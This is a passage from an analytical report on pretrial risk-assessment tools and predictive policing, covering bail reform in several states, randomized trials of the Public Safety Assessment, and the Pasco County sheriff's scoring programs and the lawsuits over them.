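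California's courts could still use risk tools after the defeat. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) explains that a separate state law requires regular validation of pretrial tools and disclosure of each factor's weight. The law requires more disclosure than Eric Loomis got in Wisconsin and is close to what the coalition had asked for.

### New York and Illinois

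New York's 2019 law ended money bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies but let courts keep using risk tools. The law requires that a tool's results be free from racial discrimination, that researchers validate the tool regularly, and that the accused and their lawyers can see it on request.

Illinois abolished money bail in September 2023, and it too kept risk tools as an option. Judges there may not deny release based on a score alone. If a judge uses a tool, the defense must receive its scoring system and may challenge its validity. Both states thus rejected the coalition's first preference, which was to do without the tools, but adopted safeguards similar to its fallback conditions.

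### LDF's 2022 report

LDF published its own plan on 27 January 2022 in "Pretrial Justice Without Money Bail Or Risk Assessments", a report by Kesha Moore of its research arm, the Thurgood Marshall Institute. Moore argued that money bail lets people with money buy their freedom and that pretrial detention costs taxpayers about $14 billion a year. Replacing bail with risk scores would "merely substitute one form of racial discrimination for another", according to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *LDF Releases New Report on Needed Reforms to Pretrial Legal Systems* (2022). The institute's web version of the report repeats the coalition's objections to biased data, secrecy and the use of arrests as a measure of danger.

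Under Moore's plan, people charged with misdemeanors or nonviolent felonies would normally go free on their own recognizance. Someone charged with a violent felony would get an adversarial hearing within 24 hours. A judge could order detention only if there was a significant risk of imminent physical danger to another person or a strong likelihood of willful flight. An agency independent of the police and probation services would send court reminders and offer voluntary referrals to treatment. Moore cited Multnomah County, Oregon, where automatic phone reminders raised court attendance by 31 percent and saved more than a million dollars in eight months.

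The report was stricter about risk scores than the 2018 statement LDF had signed. The statement allowed "corrective weights" to offset bias in the data, but Moore wrote that no statistical adjustment could yield "an accurate and fair estimate of risk within a racially biased system".

Moore's claim is too strong mathematically. Suppose again that the police catch half of the offenders in one neighborhood and a quarter in a second, so that equal offending produces recorded rearrest rates of 10 and 5 percent. An analyst who knew the shares caught could divide each rate by its share and get the true 20 percent for both. In practice, nobody knows these shares. If the analyst guessed that the police caught a third of offenders in the second neighborhood, the corrected rate there would be 15 percent, and the tool would still rate people from the first neighborhood as more dangerous. Moore's claim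 is therefore a strong practical objection, but like Dixon's in 2018, it applies mainly to tools that predict arrest.

Moore cited research that judges overestimate the risk that Black defendants will commit new crimes and underestimate it for white defendants, and therefore set bail more often and at higher amounts for Black people. Supporters of risk tools could use the same research to argue that judges need a score to correct this mistake. A score can correct it only if the score is less biased than the judge and the judge follows it, and New York's judges often did not follow the scores they were given.

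LDF's plan avoids the problem in most cases because release is automatic, so neither a judge nor a tool has to make a prediction. In violent felony cases, however, the judges whose bias Moore described would still decide who is dangerous. A defense lawyer can challenge a judge's exaggerated fear of a defendant at a hearing, but the hearing alone does not remove that fear.

### What happened when courts used the scores

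Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar, studied more than a million criminal cases from the state in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail at first but gradually returned to their old habits, and releases rose only slightly. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts, and detention fell more in rural areas than in cities. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities after accounting for regional trends.

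New Jersey's results looked much better. The state introduced its risk score in 2017, and its judiciary reported that the pretrial jail population fell by about 44 percent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. In 2017, the public defenders had credited the tool with a 90 percent release rate. But New Jersey had nearly eliminated money bail and created detention hearings at the same time, and the 44 percent drop includes the year before the reform. Black people made up about 54 percent of the jail population in 2018, the same share as in 2012.

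A randomized trial can separate a tool's effects from those of other changes around it. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported on one in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners received the Arnold foundation's Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The tool scores people from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

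The commissioners moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45 percent were released without bail when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. In the group whose scores commissioners saw, 28 percent of people had a new arrest or citation, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The trial, which covered one county, therefore supports neither the hope that the tool would reduce racial disparities nor the fear that it would worsen them.

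Griffin and colleagues suggested two reasons: the tool did not separate risky people from safe ones very well, and bail seemed to deter almost nobody. They estimated that a small bail amount would change the behavior of only about 5 percent of people, who would misbehave if released without it. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could not have helped much, and the estimate is at least as much an argument against money bail as against the score.

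The same tool affected judges differently in a second trial, in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 first arrests there, and its figures contrast sharply with the interim data from Dane County analyzed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| First arrests | 1,891 | 9,855 |
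| Tool recommended release without bail | 64% | 65% |
| Court granted it without seeing the score | 75% | 18% |
| Court granted it after seeing the score | 74% | 24% |

The tool recommended release about equally often in both places, but Dane County's commissioners were more lenient than the tool and Utah's judges were far harsher. In Utah, showing judges the score raised the share of people they released without bail by about 5 percentage points. The two-year rearrest rate was about 16 percent without the score and 17 percent with it, a difference that chance can explain. Imai and colleagues did not report the effect on racial disparities.

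Utah is therefore the best evidence that a score can get people released, but Dane County shows that this may not happen elsewhere. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing Dane County's commissioners with the tool would have imposed bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. In Imai and colleagues' analysis, the more harm one attributes to money bail, the better Utah's decisions with the score generally look. The coalition considers money bail very harmful, so the tool looks better by the coalition's own priorities on this point. But Utah's judges made these decisions from paper files, with no hearing and no defense lawyer, so the trial did not test the hearings that the coalition wanted instead.

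Evidence on race remains discouraging for both supporters and opponents of risk scores. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) found that rearrest rates differed by race among people rated low risk by COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case, and that the recorded characteristics did not explain the difference. Neighborhood conditions or uneven policing could account for it. Reform without scores can also leave disparities in place. Massachusetts has required judges since 2017 to consider what a person can afford when setting bail. The share of white people in pretrial detention then fell by 40 percent and the share of Black people by only 3.1 percent, according to a Harvard Kennedy School report that Shang (2025) summarized in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*

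The newest study of reform as a whole, the Safety and Justice Challenge's *The Impact of Jail Reduction Strategies on Community Safety* (2026), has more encouraging results. Recidivism fell in New Orleans and in Lucas County, Ohio, after officials adopted measures to reduce the jail population. The measures included a risk tool and programs that sent people to treatment instead of jail, according to the Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026). The study is therefore evidence that courts can jail fewer people safely, but it provides little evidence about whether they need a risk score to do so.

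### The fight over cash bail in Washington, D.C.

By 2025, the national argument had shifted from what should replace money bail to whether it should return. On 25 August, President Trump signed two orders against "cashless bail", meaning release without payment. One targeted Washington, D.C., which has made little use of money bail since 1992. The other directed the attorney general to list the states and cities that had substantially ended cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety, and federal agencies to identify funds they could withhold from those places.

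The congressional bill H.R. 5214 proposed to restore cash bail in Washington, D.C., and make detention mandatory for some charges. In *"Vote No" on H.R. 5107 and H.R. 5214* (2025), a letter dated 18 November, Kristina Roth of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund urged House leaders to reject the bill. Her main legal objection was that people would be jailed on an accusation, without a hearing to contest their detention. This objection is stronger than the coalition's constitutional case against risk scores, because the law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Salerno* guaranteed such a hearing.

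Roth also defended the city's record. Washington releases 88 percent of people before trial. Of those released, 89 percent are not rearrested, and 1 percent are arrested for a violent crime. She compared the city's 86 percent court attendance rate in 2024 with a national rate of about 83 percent, but the comparison is loose because the national figure comes from felony cases in large counties in 2009. In 2017, the public defenders had cited Washington's high release rate in arguing for risk tools, but Roth did not mention the tools in her letter.

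The House passed H.R. 5214 later that month and sent it to the Senate.

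## Police technology after the 2016 statement and the Pasco County cases

Chicago, Los Angeles and Santa Cruz all gave up early predictive policing systems within four years of the 2016 statement. Chicago retired its heat list in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general reported that its scores were unreliable and that arrests had counted against people even without a conviction. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020, and its police chief, Michel Moore, blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget. The Santa Cruz city council banned predictive policing that June over concerns about racial bias. Some of these reasons overlap with the coalition's, but none of the officials appears to have cited the 2016 statement.

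In December 2021, The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, published an analysis of 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 police agencies. Its reporters had found the predictions on an unsecured server. In most of these places, the neighborhoods with the most predictions had larger shares of Black, Latino and low-income residents than the neighborhoods with the fewest. PredPol replied that its software relies on crimes that victims report. The reporters had no independent measure of crime, so they could not tell whether the predictions exaggerated crime in those neighborhoods. They also could not show that the predictions led to arrests. In records from 11 departments, arrest rates in an area were about the same whether or not the software had flagged it that day.

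### How the Pasco County sheriff chose people

Sheriff Chris Nocco's office in Pasco County, north of Tampa, Florida, scored individuals under a program called intelligence-led policing, which it started in 2011. *Cair Florida, Inc. v. Nocco, Sheriff of Pasco County* (Northcutt, 2025), an appeal court opinion, describes the method. The office added up a person's arrests and suspected offences in the county over three years. It gave extra weight to other factors, including repeated appearances in incident reports as a victim or witness, so someone with a few arrests could move up the ranking by being robbed several times. Anyone of any age who reached a threshold joined a pool, and the 100 active people with the most points became the county's "prolific offenders". Deputies then checked on them periodically.

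A second list covered schoolchildren and, like the first, did not require a conviction. The office used information from the school district and the state's child welfare agency to rate students on their grades, absences and discipline referrals. It also counted police matters, such as age at first arrest, and troubles at home, such as sexual abuse, neglect or a family member in prison. According to the program's manual, the aim was to identify children "destined to a life of crime".

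The PASCO Coalition's *Data-Sharing Agreement and School Resource Officer Memorandum of Understanding* (2021), a protest letter to the school district, quotes some of the manual's cut-offs. A grade point average above 2.49 put a student "on track", 2.0 to 2.49 meant "at risk", and anything lower meant "off track". A history of abuse raised a child's score. Under the manual, police officers stationed in schools were to collect information about priority offenders' activities and friends, and to plan home visits to the students most at risk. As many as 420 students were on the list.

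The public learned of the program from two newspaper investigations in 2020. The first, *Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), reported that the prolific offender program had included almost 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them under 18. A former deputy described the orders as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." The PASCO Coalition later attributed a version of this remark to the sheriff's office itself, but it was one former employee's description.

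### The sheriff's defense

The sheriff's office denied harassing anyone. In written answers published in the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, it argued that its system "removes any opportunity for bias" because it ignores race and gender and considers only criminal history. But the formula also counted appearances as a victim or witness. A score that ignores race can still reproduce any racial skew in arrests, as the Oakland simulation showed for drug crime.

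The office made a stronger argument when it pointed out that many listed people had serious criminal records. It said Dalanea Taylor, who later sued, had 14 arrests and 55 charges, including armed burglary. It also complained that, despite more than 12,000 checks, the Times had found only seven people who said deputies had cited them, or threatened to, for breaking local property codes. The Times answered that the 12,000 checks were visits, not people. Deputies had gone to about 200 addresses more than ten times each, and its reporters had interviewed 24 families.

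The office cited a 35.6 percent fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019 as evidence that the program worked. The Times found similar falls across the eight largest police agencies in the Tampa Bay area. The office replied that several neighboring agencies also used intelligence-led policing, but four of them told the newspaper that they did not use algorithms to identify priority offenders. Violent crime per resident rose by 8 percent in the sheriff's jurisdiction by the newspaper's count, and by 4 percent according to the office's countywide figures. It fell by at least 14 percent in each of the other seven agencies' jurisdictions. These comparisons give little reason to credit the program with the fall in property crime, though they cannot prove that it failed.

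The office also disputed that the youth list was meant to find future criminals. The Tampa Bay Times counted five places where the manual described the list that way, and the office could not produce any instructions for school officers to read it differently.

### LDF and the schools

LDF first filed a public records request with the school district about its part in the program. "There is no place for predictive policing technology in school settings," said LDF fellow Clarence Okoh when LDF announced the request.

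In May 2021, the PASCO Coalition (People Against the Surveillance of Children and Over-policing) wrote to the school district asking it to stop sharing data with the sheriff, erase the lists and notify the parents of children who had been on them. Its legal argument was based mainly on the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, a federal law that generally bars schools from giving student records to outsiders without a parent's consent. A police officer who works in a school may see records for a "legitimate educational interest" but may not pass them on to the sheriff without consent or a legal exception. Florida law lets schools share records with the police only to choose or coordinate services for a child. The coalition argued that searching for future offenders served neither purpose. This argument seems strong if the sheriff's office used the records as its manual described, but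 neither of the later lawsuits tested it.

The coalition also argued that the list was probably skewed by race. Black children made up 7 percent of the district's students but received 14 percent of out-of-school suspensions and 23 percent of expulsions, and the scoring counted discipline referrals. This evidence concerns only one part of the score, and the coalition could not determine how many Black children were on the list because the sheriff would not release the necessary data.

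The school board revised the agreement that month and kept it in force. An opinion article in the Tampa Bay Times, *'Predictive policing' continues in Pasco's school; it's been amended, not ended*, dismissed the changes as cosmetic. Two years later, the coalition complained that the sheriff's analysts could still see the records of more than 66,000 students.

### The public records lawsuit

Between April and June 2021, the Florida branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR-Florida), a Muslim civil liberties group, asked the sheriff for records about the program. He released most of them but refused to give the race, age and scores of the people on the lists, even with their names removed.

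LDF, the Southern Poverty Law Center and Southern Legal Counsel, a Florida nonprofit law firm, sued on CAIR-Florida's behalf in September 2022. Southern Legal Counsel says that it led the lawsuit, with LDF and the Southern Poverty Law Center as co-counsel. In LDF's *Civil Rights Groups Sue for Public Records* (2022), LDF lawyer Alaizah Koorji said that local parents and organizations had sought "basic answers" for nearly two years.

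In spring 2023, the sheriff's office announced that it had ended the program and would hand over the records. But it refused to pay CAIR-Florida's legal costs, and the trial judge agreed that the office had done nothing unlawful. The Legal Defense Fund's *Civil Rights Organizations File Appeal in Case Involving Pasco County's Predictive Policing* (2024) announced an appeal, which the groups won on 21 May 2025.

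The sheriff had claimed several exemptions from Florida's public records law for the prolific offender records. One protects information from an active criminal investigation, but only if the police are investigating a specific act. Northcutt, writing for a unanimous court, held that it did not apply because the program's purpose was to predict future offenders. Another protects intelligence about "an identifiable person or group". The sheriff argued that the people on the lists were an identifiable group because they were on the lists. The court called this circular, since by that reasoning he could have put every resident of the county on a list and kept all of it secret. The sheriff also invoked an exemption for surveillance techniques and certain police inventories and plans, but the records contained none of these.

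The sheriff raised many more objections over the youth list, and some of its contents, such as school records, may have been confidential. But the law required the office to black out those parts and release the rest. Because the office had released nothing, it owed CAIR-Florida legal fees. CAIR-Florida won some of the disclosure that the 2016 signatories had wanted, under a public records law that does not mention algorithms, although the sheriff withheld the data for about two years.

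The case did not decide whether the program was legal, and it probably did not end the program. LDF's Amia Trigg credited the end of the program partly to CAIR-Florida's efforts. But the sheriff reported that prolific offender checks had fallen from 229 in 2021 to two in 2022, so the visits had nearly stopped before LDF sued. His lawyers attributed the drop to a staff shortage and the need to deal with fentanyl. Publicity, records requests or the separate federal lawsuit may have done more than LDF's case to end the program. According to the Fund for Investigative Journalism's *Tampa area sheriff drops controversial intelligence program*, the news that the program had ended came from documents filed in the federal case.

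### The Institute for Justice's lawsuit

The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, brought the federal case for four residents in March 2021. Taylor had been on the prolific offender list, and Tammy Heilman, Darlene Deegan and Robert Jones were parents of people on it. Deputies had cited the parents for things such as long grass and missing house numbers, and Heilman for keeping chickens in her backyard. Jones told FOX 13 that deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year and banged on the windows while his young daughter hid (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*).

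The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2024), issued in August, found nothing unconstitutional in the sheriff's written policies in themselves. Under the Fourth Amendment, officers may knock on a door for a legitimate police purpose, much as any visitor may. Whether deputies had gone beyond this depended on how often they came, at what hours, and whether the residents who had sued felt free to send them away, and the court left those questions for a trial.

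The court also left for trial the parents' claim that deputies had interfered with their family life, which the First Amendment protects, and the claim that the residents should have received notice that they or their children were listed. It rejected an argument that the Constitution separately bars punishing parents for what their children do, and it dismissed Taylor's claim that the visits had damaged a friendship.

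The two sides settled in December 2024. According to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the Institute for Justice announced that the sheriff had admitted violating the Constitution. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) comes close to such an admission, stating that deputies' checks at the residents' homes exceeded the "implied license" to knock and interfered with their family relationships and liberty. But it also states that "the Sheriff denies liability" and that accepting the settlement does not concede any party's claims. The sheriff's insurance fund paid $105,000, and his office called the settlement "strictly a financial decision" and refused to apologize.

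The sheriff's promise about the future matters more than the money. He agreed not to return to a substantially similar system of labeling prolific offenders and visiting them repeatedly without suspicion, and the federal court can enforce this. The agreement still lets him keep lists. In January 2023, his office started designating "focused offenders" without any objective scoring, and deputies may still check on these people, though not at random. Dropping the formula answers some objections to algorithms, but it leaves outsiders no formula to inspect.

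### The disparity figures

Neither lawsuit tested whether the scores were biased by race. The best available figures come from focused deterrence, a third Pasco program funded by a federal grant. It kept separate lists of violent offenders and drug offenders and covered only adults. In July 2021, the newspaper reported that the office was sending listed people letters about their "increased accountability". The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance soon suspended the grant-funded work and commissioned an outside review.

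According to Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn (2022), in *An Assessment of the Pasco County Sheriff's Office's Focused Deterrence Strategy*, a person needed 15 points and at least two recent arrests for violent or drug crimes. For the violent list, a recent firearm arrest and a recent violent record were worth five points each. Being shot added one point, as did each "quality contact" with the police. Someone with the firearm arrest, the violent record, a gunshot wound and four police contacts would reach 15. The scoring creates a feedback loop for individuals, because police attention raises the score that justifies more attention.

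The PASCO Coalition's letter *Bureau of Justice Assistance's Review of the Pasco County Sheriff's Office* (September 2023) called the results of the review "clear examples of algorithmic racism". The letter does not name LDF. The table compares the people on each list with the numbers expected if the lists matched the county's population.

| | Violent list (73 people) | Drug list (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
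| Black people on the list | 12 (16.4%) | 3 (10.7%) |
| Expected from population (8.5%) | about 6 | about 2 |
| Hispanic people on the list | 16 (21.9%) | 6 (21.4%) |
| Expected from population (16.5%) | about 12 | about 5 |

Black people were 6.7 percent of the county's total population, not 8.5 percent as the coalition wrote. The 8.5 percent is their share of Black and white residents only, which the reviewers used because the sheriff's lists recorded no other race. On that basis, Black people appeared on the violent list at about twice their share of the population. The coalition's phrase "overrepresented by rates as high as 200%" could be misread as meaning three times their share.

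Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn urged caution because moving four or five people would have changed the pattern. Still, in a random draw of 73 people from the county's Black and white residents, 12 or more would be Black only about 2 percent of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap on the violent list, but it could easily explain the Hispanic figures and the gap on the drug list.

The population comparison does not show what caused the gap. Men made up 96 percent of the violent list and 49 percent of the county, and few people would blame that gap on the algorithm alone. The coalition blamed the scoring's reliance on arrests and police contacts. That could be right, but differences in violent offending could produce the same numbers, and separating the two explanations would require outside evidence, such as hospital records or surveys of victims. The coalition made a stronger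 point when it complained that the review left out who had chosen the scoring factors and whether anyone had tested them for accuracy or bias.

The reviewers also looked for signs that being listed brought more police attention. Deputies arrested or stopped people about 0.08 times a month while those people were on a list and 0.15 times a month when they were not, and a statistical model showed no difference by race. This is some evidence against the feedback loop, but the averages do not account for time in jail, when deputies could not have stopped them. People were also put on the lists after a run of arrests, so their arrests and stops would probably have fallen anyway. The data also left out home visits, the main complaint about the older program.

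### Title VI and the end of federal disparate-impact rules

The PASCO Coalition wanted the Justice Department to investigate the sheriff under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money. It had already reminded the department of the sheriff's duties under this law in *Bureau of Justice Assistance's Review of the Pasco County Sheriff's Office* (2022). In the 2023 letter, it also asked for a ban on federal funding for discriminatory police technology.

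In January 2024, seven members of Congress, led by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, similarly urged the department to stop funding predictive policing systems until it could ensure that police would not use them to discriminate. The department had earlier told lawmakers that it lacked complete records of which grants had paid for such systems.

Both requests depended heavily on disparate impact. The coalition suggested that the sheriff's choice of scoring factors might amount to intentional discrimination, but most of its evidence showed unequal results. It cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) for the rule that neutral policies with unequal effects can violate Title VI. But that decision weakened the rule by holding that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination and that private individuals cannot sue under the federal regulations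 that prohibit disparate impact. Pasco residents therefore could not sue over the disparities under those regulations and needed the government to act for them.

The federal government has since moved away from disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing them as far as the law allows. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact parts of its Title VI regulations, which had applied to police departments that take its grants. After that repeal, a complaint like the coalition's would need evidence that officials meant to discriminate, and the difference between 8.5 and 16.4 percent is not enough to prove intent.

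Disclosure laws do not depend on Title VI, and LDF has also pursued disclosure outside Florida. It has worked on New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020, which requires the police department to publish a policy for each surveillance tool and invite public comment. The law lets residents find out what the police use, but it does not give them or the city council a veto over those tools. In 2022, LDF also submitted a comment to the Federal Trade Commission, which was considering rules on how companies collect and use personal data.
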